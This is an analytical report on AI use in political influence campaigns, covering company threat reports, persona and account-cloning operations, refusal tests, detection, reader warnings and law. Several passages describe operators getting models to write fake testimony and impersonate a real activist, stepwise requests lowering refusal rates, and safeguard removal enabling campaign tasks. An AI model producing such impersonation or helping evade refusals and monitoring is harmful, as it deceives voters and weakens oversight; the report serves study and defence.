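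Until September 2023, the site's operators copied articles from a few partisan sites and replaced the original outlet's name with their own. From 20 September, they had OpenAI's GPT-3 rewrite articles, largely from Fox News and Russian state media. They sometimes published the model's notes by mistake, including a note that an article favoured Republicans and Trump, as instructed. Other notes contained scores for each story's importance, so the operators were probably also using AI to choose articles.

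The researchers analysed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busier period beforehand. Comparing with the two months just before the switch, when the site had slowed down, would have exaggerated the increase. The range of topics also widened. A measure of how many topics each article touched on rose from 0.29 to 0.45. The researchers describe this as almost double, but it is an increase of about 55%. The site wrote more about guns, crime and international news, and less about American domestic news.

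To test whether quality had suffered, the researchers showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine, ten from before the switch and ten from after. Articles from both periods made readers more likely to agree with their main claims. The older ones were slightly more persuasive, but the difference could be due to chance. Ratings of the site's credibility differed by 1.2 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The reported P-value implies a margin of error of about ±3.6 points, so a large loss of credibility is unlikely, but a small one is possible.

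In the experiment, AI-rewritten articles matched stolen ones that professionals had written, which is a respectable result. But the operators changed their sources at the same time as their method, and readers may have been responding to either change. The researchers also can't rule out other, unseen changes, such as new staff. Morgan Wack, the study's lead author, cautions in Dolan (2025), *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility*, that the results come from a single campaign, although he suspects that they understate what AI can do for disinformation.

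The study did not measure how many people read the extra articles, and it does not attribute the yacht story's success to AI. AI made it easier to keep a fake newspaper supplied with articles, which is different from writing to readers as if from a peer.

### What operators asked the models to write

AI companies and online platforms publish reports on the operations they shut down. Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) states that every influence network it describes used generative AI in some form. One Russian network built what Meta calls "full-stack synthetic personas", in which the same invented person appears in photos and videos and has an AI-written biography. Another network backed a party in Armenia's June 2026 election and targeted Armenians abroad. One of its accounts, probably AI-generated, posed as "Ani, 25", who claimed to divide her time between Berlin and Yerevan and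 promised honest opinions about Armenia.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) reports that Chinese operators posed as Americans from various backgrounds to complain that data centres were raising ordinary families' electricity bills. They had ChatGPT write the complaints and posted them with links to real news stories. They also posed as mothers, students and workers living in the US to try to get a YouTuber, a former Chinese police officer, to criticise the country.

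A second Chinese network comes closer to invented testimony. Its accounts claimed that their ChatGPT data had been exposed and that their lives had suffered as a result. OpenAI says the claims were entirely false, but it is not neutral because it was the company under attack. It found no sign that its models had written the posts, so they may not have been written by AI.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations that used its model Claude. In Kenya, one person ordered political tweets in batches of 50 and told the model to make them look like spontaneous comments from the public. Many of the tweets praised a minister for stopping an increase in electricity prices. The same person used the same instructions to advertise shops.

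An operation that Anthropic links to officials of the United Arab Emirates used Claude to write testimony for two real, named people to give at the UN Human Rights Council. The speeches used the identity of a real Sudanese human rights organisation and never mentioned the UAE. Anthropic says in its summary that the testimony was delivered in a live session, but in its fuller account it says it can't confirm that the testimony reached its intended audience.

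The most personal case involved a real activist and an exiled Iranian opposition group. Operators had Claude read about 8,400 of the activist's posts on the messaging app Telegram, copy his style, and hold live political conversations with his contacts from a cloned account. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not know about the deception. The operators also analysed about 52,000 archived messages to build psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran, and sent an invented news headline to more than 30 contacts at once. The activist's friends already trusted him, so the operators did not have to build trust as they would have with an invented persona.

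Most of the tailoring in Anthropic's cases targeted groups rather than individuals. A French advertising agency ran about 70 fake local news sites and had Claude rewrite the same story with opposite political slants for different audiences. A Turkish technology company built a platform that used census and voting data to target each of Malaysia's 222 constituencies on race, religion and royalty. In Bangladesh, one man asked for invented news simple enough "so even village people understand". None of these operators is known to have tested whether the tailored versions worked better than a generic one, and the experiments on tailoring give little reason to assume that tailoring helped.

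Candid.Technology's *Anthropic's Claude AI exploited for hundreds of fake political personas* describes an earlier operation that sold influence to clients, in which more than 100 personas engaged with thousands of real accounts on Facebook and X.

None of these cases clearly involved fake converts like those in the #WalkAway memes. The fullest record of AI accounts with invented life stories still comes from the Zurich experiment on Reddit, which was run by researchers rather than a campaign.

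### How many people saw the messages

OpenAI and Anthropic rate each operation on the Breakout Scale, published by the think tank Brookings. The scale runs from one to six. Category one is for content that stays within a single community on one platform. Content that spreads to several platforms and communities can reach category three, and content that gets into the mainstream media can reach category four. Three cases in the table come from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), and one comes from OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026).

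| Operation | What the model wrote | Known reach | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyan politics | Tweets posing as public opinion | Stayed within fake accounts and local influencers | 1 |
| US data centres and tariffs | Short comments and cartoons | Little or no engagement for most posts | 1 |
| French agency's fake news sites | At least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages | Little engagement | 2 |
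| Fake Russian-run think tank | Posts promoting its articles, some from supposed everyday users | Few views for typical posts; 10,000 to 20,000 followers on each of its Telegram channels | 3 |
| Russian "Rybar" network | Batches of comments for many accounts | From 57 to over 150,000 views for tweets from one batch | 3 |
| Defence of an alleged cult leader in Argentina | Articles, and comments praising him | Fewer than ten reactions to typical Facebook posts; some articles on regional news sites | 4 |
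| Russian campaign in African news | Articles by an invented expert | Few followers on most Facebook pages; articles on real news sites | 4 |
| Russian campaign in the Central African Republic | Radio scripts and news posts | Daily broadcasts on a radio station | 4 |

Anthropic placed one of the nine operations it described in category one, three in category two, three in category three and one in category four. It did not rate the ninth, in which staff and contractors wrote for Russian state media.

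A high category doesn't necessarily mean a large audience. The Argentine operation reached category four because regional news sites published some of its articles, but hardly anyone responded to its Facebook posts. The Bangladeshi operation reached category three because matching videos appeared on several platforms, but Anthropic found no evidence of a wider audience.

In the Rybar case, an operator used a single prompt to generate seven tweets, and six different accounts on X each posted one. The most-viewed tweet, from an account with over 600,000 followers, got about 2,600 times as many views as the least-viewed, from an account with 827. OpenAI concludes that the number of followers probably mattered more than the use of AI to write the text. The tweets weren't randomly assigned to accounts, so differences in wording may also have played a part, but the case fits the argument that getting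 attention is harder than producing text.

The invented person who got furthest was an expert, "Dr Manuel Godsin", with a supposed doctorate from the University of Bergen. His name appeared on 53 articles online, many of them on African news sites. OpenAI could find no credible evidence that he existed. Editors looking for expert commentary may be easier to convince with a fake expert than strangers on social media are with a fake neighbour. Anthropic likewise found that material reached its widest real audiences where established radio and television outlets distributed it.

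### AI in the 2026 US midterms

American campaigns have mostly used AI openly. In 2024, three presidential candidates offered chatbots that imitated them, and a candidate for Pennsylvania's legislature used AI to make phone calls, according to the Social Science Research Council. All four lost, but their chatbots and calls attracted plenty of news coverage.

By 2026, several companies were selling chatbots that talk to voters by text message. One of them, Convos, sends mass texts hoping to start conversations, then answers with a model trained on the candidate's website, past remarks and talking points (Deseret News, 2026). Its co-founder Tom Carroll told NPR that it had worked with 10 campaigns in its first year and was aiming for more than 100 in 2026. The company encourages clients to say in the first text that the messages come from an AI, according to Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup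 Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*. In Wisconsin's Supreme Court election, the first text described its sender as "a virtual assistant".

These chatbots therefore don't pose as peers, and nobody has shown that they spread disinformation. They are still useful evidence of how many people will talk to a political AI without being paid.

The earlier estimate for a million texts uses the 1.7% response rate that one campaign reported to CBS News for its own texts, which Tadepalli cites. Of the voters who replied, 10% to 20% stayed in the conversation for an hour or more, or two to three of every thousand people the campaign texted. In Wisconsin, the organisation behind the texts told Wisconsin Public Radio that it had contacted more than 1.1 million people and over 10,000 had replied.

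Marty Santalucia of Vector Political, the vendor who claimed 5% to 10%, also told NPR that his firm had sent 2.5 million texts and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every 100 texts. Both figures could be right if many people received several texts, or if the firm doesn't count a brief reply as a conversation. Even so, a campaign would probably find that far fewer than 10% of its texts start a conversation.

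All these figures come from campaigns and the companies that work for them, and they measure replies, not opinions.

Campaigns spent far more on advertisements made with AI. Tadepalli cites a figure of at least $187 million from the Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising, and puts the Republican share at about 90%. Campaigns presumably spent most of the money on showing the advertisements, not making them. An AI-made advertisement is also usually the same for everyone who sees it, so we can learn little about personalised messages from this spending.

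Tadepalli argues that the results are evidence against AI persuasion being effective. The Republicans did most of the spending and lost badly. He reasons that if their advertisements had changed many minds late in the campaign, the party should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races.

This is good evidence against a huge effect, but it can't rule out a small one. Polls can miss by several points because they reach the wrong mix of people or misjudge who will vote. If the advertisements won Republicans one point while other errors made the polls understate Democrats by five, the polls would still have underestimated Democrats by four. The polls would also already include any opinions that changed before the pollsters called. And without AI, the campaigns would have made ordinary advertisements, so the effect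 of AI is the difference between the effects of the two kinds, which nobody can measure from an election result.

Much of the AI work in these campaigns never reached voters. AAPC's *2026 Member Survey* (2026), a poll of American political consultants, found that 57% used AI every day, but mostly for internal tasks such as drafting proposals and summarising research.

### What the public record can't show

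Companies can report only the operations they find, and these may not be typical. Suppose there are 100 clumsy campaigns and 20 skilled ones, and companies catch 90% of the clumsy ones and 10% of the skilled ones. They would report on 90 clumsy campaigns and two skilled ones. Skilled campaigns would make up about 2% of the public record but about 17% of all campaigns. Nobody knows the real detection rates. Anthropic also says it chose its cases because they were notable and new, not because they were typical.

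One of OpenAI's cases shows how easily an operation can escape notice. In October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who later became prime minister. The model refused. At the end of the month, the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The user's other reports described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts, and Chinese models running on local machines, where OpenAI can't see what they write. If the user had edited the reports elsewhere, OpenAI might never have learned of the operation. The posts OpenAI could find had hardly any views.

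Early detection also makes operations look weaker than they might have become. Anthropic often sees a campaign while its operators are still building it. It shut down the French agency's account before the fake news sites had found a real audience, so their low engagement doesn't show how many people they would have reached after another year.

No single observer sees a whole campaign. Anthropic can read what an operator asks for, but cannot track the text once it leaves Claude. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, Renée DiResta, who studies influence operations, explains that platforms can see technical signals such as login patterns and internet addresses, while outside researchers can follow a campaign across platforms. Even combined, this evidence may not show who ordered a campaign or whether it achieved anything.

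Measures of reach can be fake. The Turkish company's dashboards recorded millions of views for one Malaysian official, but the company also produced artificial views, and one request was for a million on the prime minister's account. Meta reports that about 10,400 accounts followed the Armenian network on Instagram, but some of those accounts may not belong to real people, and some followers may never have read a post.

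A campaign can reach many people without persuading them. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* reports that Russia's Internet Research Agency employed about 400 people and reached an estimated 126 million Facebook users before the 2016 US election. Researchers still disagree about its impact. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that AI can improve the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but considers it an open question whether they influence public opinion. Anthropic states that the Kenyan tweets failed to influence any real people, but it assessed how far the tweets spread, not what readers thought.

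Low reach can also hide a strong effect on a few people. Anthropic put the operation that cloned the Iranian activist's account in category two because its content spread mainly through the group's own media and accounts. The scale doesn't measure how much his contacts trusted the messages or what they may have told the operators in reply.

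## What makes such campaigns harder to run or less effective?

In experiments, AI persuasion was much less effective when the model had to stick to accurate claims, or when people were warned that a chatbot might be trying to persuade them. Neither defence helps much against an invented story posted under a human name, because the people running the campaign write the model's instructions and readers don't know they need a warning. Detecting fake accounts looks more promising than detecting false text. The law offers little protection against a false story in plain words.

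### Refusals and accuracy rules

The first obstacle to such a campaign is that an AI model may refuse to write its messages. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes tests of two Claude models, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, which newer models have since replaced. Given 600 election-related requests, half harmful and half legitimate, they responded appropriately 100% and 99.8% of the time. The rates fell to 94% and 90% in longer simulated conversations that imitated an influence operation step by step. Such an operation is harder to recognise than a single harmful request because each step may look like ordinary marketing.

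Anthropic also tested whether models could plan and run a whole campaign without human prompting. With safeguards in place, its latest models refused nearly every task. With the safeguards removed, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview completed more than half of the tasks, though Anthropic judged that they would still need a lot of human direction. Refusals therefore matter more as models improve, because lack of ability becomes less of a barrier.

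AI companies set different limits on what their models will argue for. In experiments by Costello and colleagues, GPT-5.2 mostly refused to argue for conspiracy theories, while models from three other companies complied.

An accuracy rule, which weakened GPT-4o in the same experiments, is less useful against invented experiences. A parent might ask a model to turn her notes about a neighbour's bin into a comment, and a campaign might send the same request with made-up notes. The model can't check whether either set is true, and refusing both requests would deny the honest parent legitimate help. *A Multilingual, Large-Scale Study* (Leite, Arora and colleagues, 2025), which covered eight models and 1.6 million texts, also found that refusals are less reliable when a request names a target audience.

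Companies also watch for misuse. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports on a sample of 250,000 conversations from one week, in which about 0.002% of requests broke its election rules. That would be about five conversations. But one conversation can produce a lot of material, as with the Kenyan operator who ordered political tweets in batches of 50.

### Models that anyone can download

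Refusals and monitoring work best when a company runs the model. People who download a model can run it on their own machines, write its instructions and retrain it to refuse less. The company that made it can't see what it writes or close anyone's account.

The Chinese operators behind the campaign against Sanae Takaichi had local models as well as ChatGPT. OpenAI called the wider effort "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). An organisation of that size can easily afford its own computers to run such models.

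Campaigns least need a leading model for peer-style comments, since larger models have done little better than smaller ones at writing static political messages. Refusals by the best models probably do more to prevent long persuasive conversations, where a model's capability has mattered more. Refusals also stop careless operators, and requests to a company's model leave a record that investigators can follow.

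### What the companies forbid

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, ban the use of its models for manipulation, deception, political campaigning or lobbying. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* gives examples of banned uses, including fake testimonials, fake voter letters, fake comments, individualised campaign messages for distribution (even if a person reviews each one), and chatbots that talk to voters for a campaign. Users may still get help with a speech that a person will deliver.

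Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), released the same month, gathers the company's existing bans on fake accounts and hidden senders into one section. That section covers commercial as well as political deception, and applies to building the tools for a campaign as well as writing the posts. But political campaigns no longer face a blanket ban on using Claude for personalised vote targeting, according to Rijo's *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (2026). Anthropic (2025) had already relaxed a broad ban on campaign content, which had also hindered legitimate research.

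Both companies would forbid the fake parent. Only OpenAI forbids an honest campaign from sending each voter a different message under its own name. Tailoring has added little in most experiments, so forbidding it may prevent less harm than forbidding invented people. But OpenAI's rule is easier to enforce, because a company can see that a user is generating thousands of campaign messages but can't easily tell whether the people in them exist.

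A developer's safety framework sets out which dangers it must test for and control before it releases a model. It can therefore delay a dangerous model before anyone has misused it, whereas a usage policy lets the company punish customers it has caught. In April 2025, OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk in its framework (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*), but Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own that September.

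### Finding the accounts or finding the text

A campaign still has to post its messages, and a platform can look for text that seems AI-written or for accounts that seem to belong to one operator.

A comment's text is a poor basis for deciding whether to remove it. Suppose a campaign wrote 100 of the 10,000 comments on a news site, and a detector catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of everyone else's. It would flag 90 of the campaign's comments and 495 others, so about 85% of the flagged comments would not be from the campaign. Better detection wouldn't fully solve this, because many honest people use AI to tidy up what they write. If a comment claims to come from a parent, knowing that AI wrote it doesn't establish whether that parent exists.

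A platform might look for persuasion instead. *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?* (Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues, 2026) tested this with about 65,000 AI-written texts in six languages. The texts were based on persuasive passages written by people in news articles, diplomats' posts and r/ChangeMyView. Four language models paraphrased each passage, made it more forceful or more subtle, or wrote a new text from a summary. Four models then classified each text as persuasive or not.

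The researchers measured success with the F1 score, which is high only if a detector finds most of the persuasive texts and raises few false alarms. The table compares the English scores with those for the human originals.

| AI-written version | Average change in F1 score |
|---|---|
| New text from a summary | +9.75% |
| More forceful | +5.33% |
| Paraphrased | −0.67% |
| More subtle | −20.42% |

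The same pattern appeared in the other five languages. By default, models seem to overdo persuasion, which makes it easy to spot. The bin message is probably closer to the subtle texts, because it makes its argument through a story. But even a perfect detector of persuasion would be of limited use to a platform, because real parents are also allowed to be persuasive.

Accounts leave other traces, such as when they were created, where they log in from and which other accounts they promote. Giving two hundred accounts separate devices, internet addresses and believable histories takes money and work. Each extra account gives the platform another chance to find a link between them. In the Zurich experiment, Reddit removed most of the accounts that its users had missed.

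Accounts in a swarm are harder to link when their behaviour varies, and a single account that comments once leaves little evidence. An operator who clones a trusted person's account, as in the Iranian case, doesn't need a network of unfamiliar accounts. OpenAI notes that operators seldom keep to one platform, so companies that share what they find have a better chance of connecting the parts of a campaign.

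### Warning the reader

Researchers have tested whether readers can learn to resist the messages that get through. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) describes two experiments with 3,208 Americans in total. Each person talked to a chatbot that tried to change their view on a political topic. Some also saw a brief warning that people can instruct such models to persuade, and that the models may present information selectively. The warning roughly halved the change in people's beliefs (a 48.1% reduction, 95% interval 36.8% to 59.5%).

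Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also roughly halved a chatbot's effect by showing people its instructions, including its hidden aim. A plain AI label has had almost no such effect, probably because it doesn't tell people what the sender wants.

A warning fits a chatbot better than a forum, where the reader doesn't know which commenters are fake. The forum could warn everyone that campaigns sometimes pose as residents, but that would cast doubt on real residents as well. To see whether a warning does more good than harm, researchers measure discernment:

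*discernment = average belief in true items − average belief in false items*

Suppose people rate true stories 70 out of 100 and false ones 40. A warning that lowers these ratings to 65 and 25 improves discernment, the gap between the two, from 30 to 40. A warning that lowers them to 55 and 25 leaves discernment at 30 and only makes people more suspicious.

The warning in the chatbot experiments did not significantly reduce trust in generative AI, but other interventions have had unwanted effects. In *Echoes of Doubt*, an experiment with 897 Canadian adults, videos about how people can use AI to create political disinformation made online news less believable to participants. *Specific media literacy tips improve AI-generated visual misinformation discernment* tested advice on spotting AI-generated images. The advice lowered belief in false headlines with such images, but also in real headlines.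 Detailed tips still improved discernment more than general ones.

*Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025), a study of 1,200 people, found that tips helped people spot fake images without making them worse at judging real ones. But a competently written message has no equivalent of the visible mistakes, such as a badly drawn hand, that a fake image may contain.

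Giving people corrective information before they see misinformation lowers its credibility by 0.17 to 0.43 standard deviations, according to Tech Policy Press. The range comes from a meta-analysis of 24 publications with 33,801 participants, described in the Social Science Research Council's *New Synthesis Report*. The figures are for how credible people rated the misinformation, not how much their opinions changed.

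### Answering rumours with AI

Prebunking means explaining why a particular false claim is wrong before people come across it, which can be more precise than general advice. In *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation* (2024), Mitchell Linegar of Caltech and colleagues tested prebunking with 4,293 registered American voters. Some read an AI-written article about an election myth, while others read one about an unrelated subject. The prebunking articles reduced belief in the myths, and the effect lasted at least a week.

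Articles countering election rumours worked as well when AI wrote them alone as when people helped improve them, according to Caltech. The researchers had fixed the structure beforehand, and a model could fill it in for each new rumour, so election officials could do most of the careful work before a campaign begins. Savat (2026), in *Using AI to fight election misinformation works, WashU research finds*, reports that this could let officials respond as fast as false stories spread.

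Prebunking, which means countering false claims before people hear them, requires someone to guess what those claims will be. A council that expects a rumour about rats could publish its figures on rat complaints early, but it couldn't predict a story about one commenter's mother. It could still warn residents that a few such stories, true or not, don't show how common the problem is.

Fact-checkers can also use AI to correct false beliefs people already hold. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, recruited 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. An AI discussed each person's own claim with them, which reduced their confidence in it compared with an unrelated conversation or a simple statement that the claim was wrong. Adapting the arguments to people's values worked no better than giving them relevant information, much as in the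 experiments on tailoring. The strongest believers changed most, perhaps partly because they had further to move.

Correcting a false belief doesn't necessarily teach people to recognise the next one. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, followed 67 people for a month as they judged news headlines and discussed them with an AI. The conversations reduced false beliefs but did not make people lastingly better at telling real news from fake. Repeated fact-checks may work better. Bowles, Croke and colleagues (2025), in *Sustaining Exposure to Fact-Checks*, found that people in South Africa who received fact-checks on WhatsApp for six months became better at resisting later misinformation, although their wider media habits were hard to change.

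### What the law covers

Most of the relevant laws target hidden sponsors, automated accounts or faked recordings. Few of them apply to a false personal story as such.

| Law | In force since | What it covers | An invented story in plain text |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, ban on manipulation | 2 February 2025 | AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm | Only if it distorts people's decisions and serious harm is likely |
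| EU AI Act, disclosure | 2 August 2026 | Chatbots, deepfakes, and AI text that informs the public on matters of public interest | Possibly, with an exception for text under human editorial control |
| EU political advertising rules | 10 October 2025 | Paid or organised political messages | Yes, if a campaign is behind it, but the rules require a label and not a true story |
| California's bot law | 1 July 2019 | Automated accounts that deceive people to influence a sale or a vote | Yes, if software runs the account |
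| State laws on election deepfakes | Varies | Mostly faked images, audio and video | Usually no |

The AI Act's ban covers only manipulation that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. An invented story that leads parents to refuse a vaccine might qualify, because a child could fall seriously ill, but a story about bins almost certainly wouldn't. A prosecutor would also have to show that the technique impaired people's ability to make an informed decision, which is difficult when each reader saw one comment among many.

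The Act's disclosure rule is more relevant to such campaigns. Organisations that publish AI-written text to inform the public on matters of public interest must say that AI wrote it, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. A secret campaign is unlikely to claim that exception or add the label. Providers of AI systems must also mark their output so that software can recognise it, though the EU gave them extra time for systems already on the market.

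AI labels may achieve little even when campaigns use them. The American Prospect (2026) describes a deepfake in which the Texas politician James Talarico appears to read his old posts aloud. The Republican committee that released it put the words "AI Generated" in tiny letters in one corner, where many voters might miss them.

The EU's political advertising rules require a message to identify its sponsor, which would undermine a post that claims to come from a neighbour. They also forbid advertisers to use personal data to target people online without their separate, explicit consent, and they ban profiling based on sensitive data such as religion or political opinions. The rules do not cover unpaid personal opinions, and a fake resident's posts would look like those. Meta and Google responded to the rules by ending political advertising in the EU, which closes one paid route to voters but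 does not address fake accounts.

California's law, unusually, covers ordinary text. It forbids using a bot that hides its artificial identity in order to deceive someone about a message's content and influence their vote. But it defines a bot as an account for which software produces all or nearly all of the posts, so an account may not count if an employee chooses AI-written stories and posts them under a false name.

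More than half of US states have laws on election deepfakes, but most of these laws protect real candidates from faked recordings. An invented parent does not imitate a real person, and the federal rule on false testimonials covers only businesses.

### The free-speech objection

A law against invented personal stories would face strong objections, especially in the United States, where the law gives considerable protection to both lies about one's own life and anonymous political messages. Xavier Alvarez, a member of a Californian water board, falsely claimed at a public meeting that he had won the Medal of Honor. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down the law that had made his lie a crime. The Court had already struck down an Ohio ban on anonymous campaign leaflets in 1995.

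There are good reasons for that protection. A council employee who criticises the new bin rounds may need a false name to keep her job. Officials with the power to punish false stories could also use it against true ones that embarrass them, because it is hard to prove what happened to a neighbour's bin. Courts have applied the same principles to AI. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive election deepfakes because it violated the right to free speech.

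A law could ban deception about who is speaking, such as one paid operator posing as two hundred residents, without requiring a court to decide whether the messages are true. It would still have to exempt individuals who use a single false name to protect themselves, perhaps by applying only to paid or automated networks.

Supporters of regulation can also distinguish persuasion from manipulation, which Simon thinks people often conflate. On this view, free speech is meant to protect a reader's freedom to judge, and misleading the reader about a witness takes some of that freedom away. But even with this distinction, it is still dangerous to let a government decide which speakers are manipulative.

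Disclosure is a milder remedy because it adds information and leaves the message in place. It still takes away anonymity, the issue in the Ohio case, so a rule for large sponsors is easier to defend than one for everybody. American courts also allow governments to punish lies told to obtain money. Someone who poses as a patient to sell a worthless cure is therefore easier to prosecute than someone who does so only to talk parents out of a vaccine.
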